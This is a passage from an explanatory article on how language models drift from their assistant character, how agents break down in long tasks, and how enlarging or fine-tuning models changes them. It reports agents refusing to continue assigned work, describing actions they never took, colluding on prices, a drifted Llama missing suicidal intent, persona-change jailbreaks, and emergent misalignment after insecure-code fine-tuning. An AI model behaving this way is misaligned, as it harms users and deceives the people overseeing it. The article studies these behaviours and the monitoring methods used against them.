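With *v* scaled to length one, a new reply's position on the axis is h · v, where *h* is the list of activations for that reply. Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If ordinary replies average (4, 1) and the characters average (1, 1), the axis is (1, 0). A reply with activations (2, 5) then has position 2, closer to the characters than to the usual assistant. The second number, which might encode the subject of the conversation, does not affect the position.

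The researchers also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most, without using the ordinary replies. They found a similar direction in all three models, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily gave themselves human names and invented birthplaces. A stronger push made two of the models write mystical prose. The axis therefore influences a model's character rather than merely correlating with it.

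To measure drift in three models, Lu and colleagues had other AIs play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. In coding and writing, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they moved far towards the other end. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user. The turn limit was the same in all four areas, so the difference came from the subject of the conversations.

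The meaning of the user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it. Much of the apparent gradual drift may therefore be the model responding at each step to a user whose messages are becoming more intense. The analysis can't exclude a separate effect of the history, because a user's tenth message depends on the nine before it. Putting late messages at the start of new conversations would separate the two effects.

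One of the researchers' examples suggests that a model can return to its usual character with the whole conversation still in its context window. Qwen began a conversation playing an unscrupulous adviser and answered unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the range typical of the assistant character, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

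The researchers combined 2,750 opening exchanges, in which a model played some role, with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant's usual character, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance isn't harmful in itself, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant and only the demon gave many harmful answers. A drifted model is less predictable, which is sometimes dangerous. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama gradually presented its relationship with the user as special and then failed to recognise clear signs of suicidal intent.

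### Holding a model in its usual range

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by restricting the activations directly, which they call activation capping. If a reply's position on the axis falls below a threshold τ, they raise it to τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the two-number example, a threshold of 3 would change (2, 5) to (3, 5) and leave a reply at position 4 unchanged. The method alters only the part of the activations that lies along the axis, and only when the model leaves its normal range. To be useful, it had to act on several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

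Capping reduced harmful replies to requests meant to change a model's persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Such requests had succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, so many harmful replies remain. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests on which they report results, and other settings did reduce some abilities. None of the tests covered fiction or role play, where a user may want the model to leave its usual character. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

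The method needs access to the activations, so the company running a model could use it, but an ordinary customer couldn't. It does show that a change of character can have a fairly simple internal sign, which an engineer could monitor during the conversation.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

A fifteen-turn conversation is short compared with a working day. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied real sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly for programming. The longest session analysed in detail had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as reading a file or running a test.

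To avoid disturbing the session, the researchers copied its history at 12 points and asked a model an unrelated question at the end of each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after the coding history it might answer "Python" and explain why. As a control, they replaced the history with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the cautious assistant. The drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real history.

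Scores fell by at least 0.3 in 17 of 23 models from ten organisations. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the changes ranged from a drop of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a slight rise. But all 23 models received the same history, produced by a Claude model, so some may have picked up Claude's manner from the text. The experiment doesn't show how they would change after a session of their own.

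Across 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. In the main tests, the models saw only about 30,000 characters of history at each point, or roughly 7,500 tokens, which might have been too little for the drift to build up. But the researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with the full histories. Histories from unrelated sessions, or with their parts shuffled, had a similar effect. A few thousand tokens of real work seem to be enough to change a model's manner, and further work of the same kind adds little.

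Coding assistants often compact a long session by replacing its older part with a summary. Over 169 such events, the model's average drift from its original manner changed by only 0.03 points. A summary removes most of the text but still shows that the model is in the middle of a coding job, which may be enough to produce the drift.

How much of this counts as a change of character is debatable. The models still identified themselves as AI, and a stated preference for Python is harmless. In the larger set of sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge. But the averages from five different judge models differed even in sign, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges' results were more consistent on which models drift more. Newer models also differ widely, with Claude Opus 5 drifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

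When asked for a single command with no introduction, Anthropic's models more often broke the format after the real history, and several models from other companies wrote far longer answers. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats. When the models continued the same coding task, the real history made their next action more accurate because it contained the file names and error messages they needed. Clearing the history would restore the model's manner but also remove this information.

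### Reminders

Ding and colleagues found that inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor, returned nearly every model to top scores. The anchor states that the model is an AI assistant and includes one example of a correctly formatted answer.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the reminder partly supplies the expected answer. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and several of the test questions ask about preferences. On four other formatting tasks, the anchor raised compliance by 8 percentage points, but so did a placebo of the same form that didn't mention the model's character. Repeating the current instructions also brought the scores to the top. A recent, clear instruction seems to matter more than restoring the model's identity, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines the model's position.

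Reminders also help a model keep a character other than its default one. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which four models played students with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated 18 symptoms after every fourth turn to see whether the student still behaved as described.

Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method reduced drift by 87% by using a second model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write a specific correction. None of these methods stopped drift completely. Intervening only after the ratings showed drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, so monitoring was mainly useful for deciding what to correct. One proposed cause of drift is that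 the original instructions receive a shrinking share of attention as the conversation grows.

### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, there is no human user to change the subject if the conversation drifts. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model.

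They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and removed what was common to all replies on the same topic. Conversations between copies began in much the same place but ended in regions characteristic of each model. The researchers call these regions attractors, meaning states towards which a system tends to move. For every model, the distance from its region to the nearest other region was larger than the spread within its own. The regions remained when the researchers removed the debating roles or repeated selected conversations.

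A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose each model has a habitual level of flattery, *p*, and copies a fraction *k* of any difference between its partner's level, *x*, and its own habit. Its next reply then has the level

y = p + k(x − p)

If two copies of a model talk and *k* is below 1, any deviation shrinks with each reply, so both settle at *p*. If two different models talk, the one with the smaller *k* moves less from its own habit. For example, a model with a habit of 0 and a copying fraction of 0.2 settles at about 0.9, while its partner, with a habit of 10 and a copying fraction of 0.6, settles at about 4.5, more than halfway to the first model's habit.

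Ko and Geiping found this kind of imbalance. By their measure, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints on average, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. Percentages near 50 are weak evidence of attraction, because a reply equally far from both endpoints would also score 50%. Most replies ended up well away from the line between the two endpoints. The difference between models is more informative, and so is their behaviour. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

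In the toy model, deviations grow when *k* is above 1. With *k* = 1.1, a deviation grows by 10% with each reply and is nearly seven times as large after 20. This may be what happened when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely with each other in 2025. As Ko and Geiping recount, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols, and one proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly intensified version of its partner's tone. But in Ko and Geiping's discussions without assigned positions, the models' opinions settled rather than becoming steadily more extreme.

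### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Some agents have lost track of their task altogether. The best-known examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models of that time ran a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep unlimited notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

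Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task for five hours. But every model had runs that failed badly. These failures usually began with a small mistake. The agent read a delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery, before the goods had arrived. A person would have waited or checked again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime, and wrote to the FBI. Each time it was then told to continue, it insisted that the business no longer existed. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions without carrying them out.

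Backlund and Petersson asked whether a full memory had caused these breakdowns. Across nine models, the average day on which an agent's sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. With nine data points, the true correlation could lie between about −0.56 and 0.75, so the result doesn't exclude a link. But it shows that agents can break down well before their memory is full and can also keep working long afterwards.

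A fixed window may nevertheless help to prolong a breakdown. Once an agent has sent enough complaints, they push older, ordinary business out of the latest 30,000 tokens, leaving the agent little else to continue. New information can sometimes end the breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote hundreds of messages of despair, then noticed the date of a delivery email, stocked the machine and resumed sales.

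The researchers also varied the size of the memory directly, a test few others have made with a working agent. They gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more memory did worse. Agents in all three settings used their note-taking tools about equally often, so extra notes don't explain the better results with less memory. But the researchers tested only one small model, with five runs per setting and large differences between runs, so the result is suggestive at best.

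Current models do much better on the successor test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agents again start with $500 and have about 69,000 tokens of context, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182 in a version with competing machines. An average that high makes frequent early collapses unlikely, though it could hide an occasional failed run. The models' misconduct was also coherent. They coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had suggested.

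Coherence is still far from skill. The test's designers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the standard version. In an earlier trial, the version of Claude that ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's office lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

An agent that works for months can't keep everything in its context window. Many systems therefore have it write down lessons from past tasks and revise them. Zhang and colleagues, whose padding experiment showed little harm from length alone, found that such notes often improve at first and then deteriorate.

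Their clearest case used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19 with the notes in its context window. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

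The pattern also appeared when capable agents could freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows their percentage accuracy on such puzzles.

| Model | Without notes | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its notes at the end, but the other three would have done as well or better without any.

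Each revision loses some information. A lesson that applied to only one kind of task can become a general rule, and the next revision then starts from that faulty rule. In an online shopping test, one stored routine led an agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the item, and deleting that routine improved the agent's results.

Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of the process at a time to find out which did the most harm. GPT-5.4 scored 43% on the puzzles with ordinary rewriting, 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, 70% when it could only add notes and couldn't see the earlier ones while writing, and 77% when it had the original records of past tasks and no summaries.

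Rewriting the notes mostly reduced accuracy and left the agents' character much the same. But as in conversational drift, a model's output becomes its input, so small errors can build on one another. A larger window is part of the remedy because it lets an agent keep the original records for longer, with less need to replace them with its own summaries.

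## Enlarging the network itself: width, depth and stability

Engineers can also enlarge the network itself by widening its layers or adding more of them. Long before anyone trained a language model, researchers asked whether such growth destabilises a system, and they found a simple condition for stability in randomly connected systems.

### When random systems become unstable

Gardner, working under the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby at the University of Illinois, simulated systems of two to ten parts in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968). Each part on its own returned to rest after a disturbance. Gardner linked the parts with influences of random sign and strength and checked whether the whole system still settled. For a 75% chance of settling, about 37% of the possible links had to be absent in a system with three parts, 65% with five and 83% with ten. In 1970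 he and Ashby suggested that large random systems would stay stable up to a critical number of links and then suddenly become unstable.

Two years later the ecologist Robert May gave a formula for this. Let *n* be the number of parts and *C* the connectance, which is the chance that one part directly affects another. Let σ be the typical strength of an influence, relative to how strongly each part returns to rest on its own. A large random system is almost certainly stable if

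σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With a strength of 0.2, a connectance of 0.2 and 100 parts, the left side is 0.2 × √20, or 0.89, so the system is stable. With 200 parts it is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26, and the system is unstable, although the individual parts and links are the same as before.

The square root appears because influences of random sign partly cancel. In the system of 100 parts, each part receives about 20 influences, and their sum is typically only √20 times as large as one of them. When that sum outweighs the part's own tendency to return to rest, disturbances grow instead of dying out. This change is abrupt, as it is in an overloaded Hopfield network.

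Real systems are not random, however, and their structure can change the threshold considerably. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) compared three kinds of species network with a strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1. They contained the same strengths in different arrangements. Random networks became unstable at 41 species. Networks of predators and prey became unstable only at 303, because more hares lead to more lynxes, which reduce the number of hares again. Networks in which the two species in each pair affected each other in the same direction became unstable at 15, because disturbances reinforced themselves. Realistic structure doesn't always help, since the predator-prey networks became less stable when Allesina and Tang arranged them like real food webs.

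Growth is also harmless if the interactions weaken as the system grows. In May's formula, doubling the number of parts from 20 to 40 doesn't affect stability if the interaction strength falls from 0.2 to 0.14, because 0.14 × √40 is again 0.89. Hanson's proposal to add neurons everywhere in the same proportion would therefore probably require weaker connections.

But a system that recovers well from a disturbance may still tolerate modification badly. Hastings reports in *Stability of large complex systems* that, when interaction strength is suitably scaled, more complex systems recover better from disturbances to their state, but their behaviour is more sensitive to changes in their rules.

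### Why initial weights depend on width

A neural network most closely resembles May's random systems just before training, when its weights are random. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the *n* inputs are about 1 in size and the weights have a typical size of σ, the sum is typically σ√n. Weights of 0.05 give a sum of about 1 with 400 inputs and about 2 with 1,600. In a simple network of 30 layers, each 1,600 units wide, the sums would double at every layer and end up about a billion times too large. Engineers prevent this by giving the initial weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the sum near 1 at any width.

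Training upsets this balance because it adjusts the weights in response to the activations that pass through them. The adjustments therefore line up with the activations, and their effects add up in proportion to *n* instead of partly cancelling and growing in proportion to √n.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a tiny network that sends one number to *n* units and adds up their results. With ordinary initial weights, the output is about the same size at any width. One training step then adds a small multiple, θ, of each unit's incoming weight to its outgoing weight. This changes the output by θ times the sum of the squared incoming weights, or about θn. If θ is 0.01, the output changes by about 2.6 with 256 units and about 82 with 8,192.

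Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for the whole network would compensate, but other parts of a wide network, such as those that turn tokens into numbers, would then hardly learn at all. Yang and colleagues' solution, maximal update parametrisation, sets the initial weights and learning rate separately for each kind of layer, so that a training step changes the activations by a similar amount at any width. In the tiny network, the outgoing weights start at about 1/n and learn *n* times more slowly, while the incoming weights learn *n* times faster. One step then changes the output by about 0.02 at either width. In a transformer, the method also divides attention scores by *d* instead of √d, because training makes queries and keys line up.

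### Tuning a small model for a large one

With the new scaling, settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. In image classifiers with conventional scaling, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the widest network performed very badly, or failed to train, at the rate that was best for the narrowest. With the new scaling, the best rate stayed the same. In a translation system, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under conventional scaling but worked well under the new one.

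Yang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with 6.7 billion weights. They chose its settings by experimenting on a model of 40 million weights, which took 7% of the computation needed to train the large one. Their model outperformed the original of the same size and was about as good as one twice as large. Some of the gain may have come from a different way of encoding position and from more precise arithmetic. They needed the extra precision because training often diverged without it, so correct scaling did not remove every source of instability.

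Depth turned out to be harder. Each layer of a transformer adds its output, F(h), to a running list of numbers, *h*. To stop many layers from adding too much, engineers can shrink each contribution according to the number of layers, *L*:

h ← h + L^(−α) · F(h)

Some theorists had favoured an α of ½ and argued that no value would let settings carry over properly. But *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that with an α of 1, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. At 1.9 billion weights, this saved about 12% of the computation compared with scaling for width alone, and 34% in an unusually deep model of 179 layers. The paper argues that with an α of ½, layers learn little beyond a nearly linear adjustment of what they computed at the start of training, which wastes much of the depth.

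*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) explains the disagreement. The right exponent depends on how many transformations each layer's contribution passes through. The older rule suits contributions that pass through only one, but those in a transformer pass through several, and when the older rule was used there, the best learning rate again shifted as depth grew.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended the approach to other aspects of training, including its length. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) confirmed the depth rule for networks of 3 to 192 layers trained with newer methods of adjusting weights. The width rule was less exact with these methods because it assumes an infinitely wide network, and the best settings still shifted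 at realistic widths.

### Growing attention scores in Kimi K2

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot ran into an instability while preparing to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion take part in processing each token. The company used Muon, a method of adjusting weights that lets a model learn more from each token than the usual method does. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, describes a test run of a smaller model with 53 billion weights, in which the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. The team regarded scores that large as a common cause of sudden jumps in prediction error, and sometimes of training failing completely.

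This may be because the attention formula uses the exponential of each score. Raising a score of 1,000 by 1%, or ten points, multiplies that token's attention weight relative to the other tokens by about 22,000. A small change to the network's weights can therefore move nearly all of a head's attention from one token to another. Scores also grow faster than the weights behind them, because a score is the product of a query and a key. If both become 10% larger, the score grows by 21%.

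The existing remedies did not suit Kimi K2. Capping the attention scores does not stop the queries and keys from growing. Normalising the queries and keys, which tended to lower long-text scores in the OlmPool models, was incompatible with Kimi K2's compressed form of attention because it never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

The team therefore limited the weights that produce the scores. After each training step, their rule, QK-Clip, looks up the largest score, *S*, that each head produced. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the rule multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by

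√(τ/S)

With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, this factor is ½. Halving both sets of weights reduces the score to a quarter, or 100. Only a few heads had growing scores, so the rule did not change the others. Because all heads share one part of the keys, the team left that part unchanged and scaled the corresponding part of the query by the full factor τ/S.

In the full training run, the largest scores soon reached 100 and stayed there. After about 30% of the steps, they fell to a normal range without any change to the threshold. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in prediction error.

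Moonshot could prevent this breakdown because the team knew which internal quantity to watch and saw it growing in a smaller model. They did not need to know what the affected heads did. But the diagnosis does not explain why Muon makes scores grow more often than the usual method does.

Clipping doesn't prevent every instability. In *Musec* (2026), Muon with clipping failed to train two of three small models at the highest learning rate, and its prediction error still oscillated when the learning rate was lower. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes using the same rule with a threshold of 100 in the main training and 200 for texts of 256,000 tokens. The higher threshold makes sense because a relevant token's score must exceed the others by more in a longer text.

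### Enlarging a finished model without changing its output

These rules all apply to networks that engineers build at full size and train from the start. The worry about misfiring parts applies more directly to enlarging a finished network, which engineers can do without changing what it computes.

To widen a layer, engineers can copy a unit and split its outgoing weight between the two copies. A unit with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 contributes 12 to the next layer. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, so the total is the same. To deepen a transformer, they can insert a layer whose output weights are all zero. The new layer adds nothing to the numbers passing through it, so the later layers receive exactly what they received before.

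The best-known version of this approach, Net2Net, dates from 2016. Its purpose, according to *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024), is to avoid a period of poor performance after the enlargement. But *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) points out that most versions for transformers preserve the network's output only approximately. Normalisation is one obstacle, because it depends on averages across a layer. If a layer has two activations, 1 and 3, and only the 3 is copied, the average rises from 2 to 2.33, which changes how the layer rescales them.

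When the method is exact, the enlarged model has the same abilities and character as the original, so enlargement alone cannot destabilise it. But the model gains nothing until it is trained further, and that training may change its abilities or its character. If two identical copies of a unit had equal outgoing weights, training would adjust them identically and they would remain identical, so engineers have to introduce some difference between them. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) examines how to choose among several widened versions of a model when little computing power is left to train them.

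### Copying layers and training again

A cruder way to deepen a model is to stack copies of its existing layers. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes taking two copies of a model, removing the last few layers from one and the first few from the other, and joining them. The original model has 32 layers, so removing eight from each copy leaves 48 in the new one. Layer 24 passes its output to a copy of layer 9, which received only the output of layer 8 in training. Stacking two whole copies would have created a far greater mismatch, because layer 32 would have fed layer 1.

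The joined model performed worse than the original at first, but it recovered quickly with further training. The mismatch still hurts performance when training is short. *LESA* (2025) enlarged an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 32 to 48 layers using several methods. After 3,000 training steps, perplexity was 9.82 with SOLAR's method and 6.06 with LLaMA Pro, which inserts layers with zero output.

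Developers still choose where to add layers largely by rules of thumb and trial. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) duplicated the layers that changed their input least, on the assumption that a second pass through them would do little damage. *Babel* (2025) tried several positions and starting weights for the new layers and picked from those that disturbed the model least at first.

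### Repeating layers without any training

In 2024 a developer known as dnhkng repeated seven middle layers of a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2-72B without changing any of its weights. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports that the resulting model reached the top of a public leaderboard for open models, although he had chosen the layers using other tests. *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026) reports that repeating a single layer had no effect and repeating too many made the model worse. He suspects that the seven layers form a functional unit that works only as a whole.

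His result seems to be an exception. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply repeating layers usually harms a model. A block of layers changes its input *x* by some amount, and the later layers have learned to work with the result of one such change. Repeating the block applies roughly twice the change. Chen and colleagues instead run the block *K* times and apply only a fraction of the change each time:

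x ← x + (g(x) − x)/K

where g(x) is the block's normal output. As a toy example, take a block that increases a number by half. It turns 1 into 1.5, and a plain repetition gives 2.25. Two half-sized changes give 1.56, which is much closer to what the later layers expect.

A refined version of this method raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights by 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But even the smaller steps work only for a few layers. In a model with 28 layers, treating the middle four raised the average score by 0.55 points. Treating six lowered it by 0.82 points, and treating all 28 lowered it by 27.73 points, to half its original level.

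It is still surprising that repeating layers works. *Transformer Layers as Painters* suggests it may work because the middle layers represent information in a common form, so each can use the others' output. They may share this form because every layer adds to the same list of numbers rather than replacing it.

Repeating layers may not improve a model enough to justify the extra computation, which the model has to do for every token it writes. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) compares models that repeat layers with matching models that had the same training but no repetition. The table shows their average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems after brief fine-tuning.

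| Size of Qwen3.5 model | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion weights | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion weights | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion weights | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model improved, and the small losses in the other two were not statistically significant. Repetition also did not help the larger models on harder tests, where the 9-billion-weight model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion-weight one, so the lack of gain cannot be explained simply by the problems being too easy. A rule that made the smallest model stop reasoning and answer before its token limit raised its accuracy from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than repetition gave. When the rule was applied to both twins, the one with repeated layers still scored a few points higher.

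A badly chosen repetition can harm a model. When Sukthanker and Cameron applied one training method to a model that had already learned to reason, its average score fell from 60.3% to 51.0%, a large loss of accuracy but not a breakdown.

### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

The theory of width and depth is about whether training stays stable and how the loss falls. Loss is the average prediction error, and perplexity is its exponential. Dey and colleagues describe how loss falls with the amount of computation, *F*, by the formula

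loss = (F/a)^(−b)

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much computation would lower the loss by about 11%. Such a forecast can be good even if nobody knows what the larger model will have learned.

A model with a lower loss can also do worse on a particular test. Yang and colleagues' version of GPT-3 had a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a comparison model trained with the original settings, and did better on most tests. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 73.5% with no worked examples in the prompt, and the comparison model scored 70.8%. With several examples, the new model improved only to 74.7%, while the comparison model rose to 77.1%.

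A model's loss can even improve without any gain in ability. Sukthanker and Cameron found that many repetitions of layers lowered perplexity only by making the model less confident. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right 80% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its perplexity is about 2.5. If it makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 80%, its perplexity falls to about 1.65.

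Repeating layers in Qwen2-72B also affected different abilities unevenly. *RYS XLarge*, the description published with the enlarged model, lists improvements of 17.7% on multi-step reasoning about stories and 8.2% on hard mathematics, but a decline of 2.1% on following instructions. The theory of scaling would not have predicted this pattern.

The theory cannot predict abilities in this way because the small model and the large one compute different things. Yang and colleagues note that tuning on the small model is useful only if the two share their best settings despite this difference. If they computed the same thing, nobody would need the large one. The researchers regard it as an unsolved puzzle that the best settings stop changing at widths where the network's behaviour still changes considerably.

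An average over all tokens also hides changes that affect only a few of them. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text are answers to arithmetic problems, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The probability it typically gives the right token rises from about 14% to 61%, which could turn a model that can hardly do arithmetic into one that is fairly useful for it. But the average loss falls by only 0.015, which is easy to overlook in an average of about 2. A habit such as flattering the user might affect even fewer tokens, so it could become stronger or weaker in a larger model while the loss fell exactly as predicted.

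## Changing a trained model without knowing how it works

Any change to a trained model can have effects that its engineers did not forecast, whether they lengthen its window, add layers or fine-tune it for a new task. The general argument for caution has three premises:

- The parts of the model depend on one another in ways that nobody fully knows.
- Engineers choose the change for the sake of one effect, or a few.
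- Their tests cover only some of its other effects.

If all three hold, a change can do harm that nobody sees before release. This argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's argument about the brain. It requires that nobody knows how the parts are connected, but not that the parts tolerate only small changes.

### How much the premises prove

The parts of a trained network almost certainly depend on one another, since training fits them together and one weight can serve many behaviours. But we can't infer from this how many behaviours a given change will alter. Suppose a change alters 200 behaviours, each alteration has a 1% chance of being harmful, and tests catch 60% of the harmful ones. Each alteration then has a 0.4% chance of doing unseen harm, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the change alters only ten behaviours, the chance is about 4%. The strength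 of the argument therefore depends on how widely changes spread, which we can learn only from experiments.

Engineers can train a model for more than one effect at a time. When they fine-tune it on legal documents, they can mix in ordinary conversations so that training also corrects any loss of conversational skill. This protects the behaviours they thought to include, but may not protect others.

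Tests have the same weakness, and they are also finite. If harmful answers occur at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* test answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 3/n. A test of 400 answers with no harmful ones is compatible with a true rate of 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 harmful answers a day in a service that gives a million. A longer test could rule out lower rates, but it would still miss harmful answers to questions that nobody thought to ask.

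### Training on insecure code

The most drastic side effects on record are breakdowns of the whole model. In 2024, researchers found that a popular method for editing a single fact in a language model occasionally caused such a breakdown, and that removing one particular weight out of billions could make a model produce gibberish. These cases are now mostly in the past. Later work traced many of the failed edits to an inconsistency in the editing program, and very few weights matter that much.

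Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues accidentally found the best-known example of an unexpected change in a model's character. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

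The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a summary of the version *Nature* published in January 2026. The researchers expected this, but they did not expect the model to answer questions unrelated to code by recommending that AI enslave humans, or that a bored user take expired medication. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

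*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Training on flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The code's apparent purpose also matters, since the same flawed code that helps a teacher who asked for it would harm a customer who didn't.

Standard safety tests might well have missed the change, because the model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. They found the problem only because they were studying how well models can describe themselves. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment with human values at 40, so they tried asking it innocuous questions. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much less often than this model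 did.

### What replications found

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly malicious, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. The researchers supplied only scores that favoured wrong answers, with no examples to imitate.

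Other replications found the effect inconsistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points. But among open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, three showed it with one random seed and not with another, and six never showed it. Models that had behaved better before the training deteriorated more, perhaps partly because their behavior had more room to worsen.

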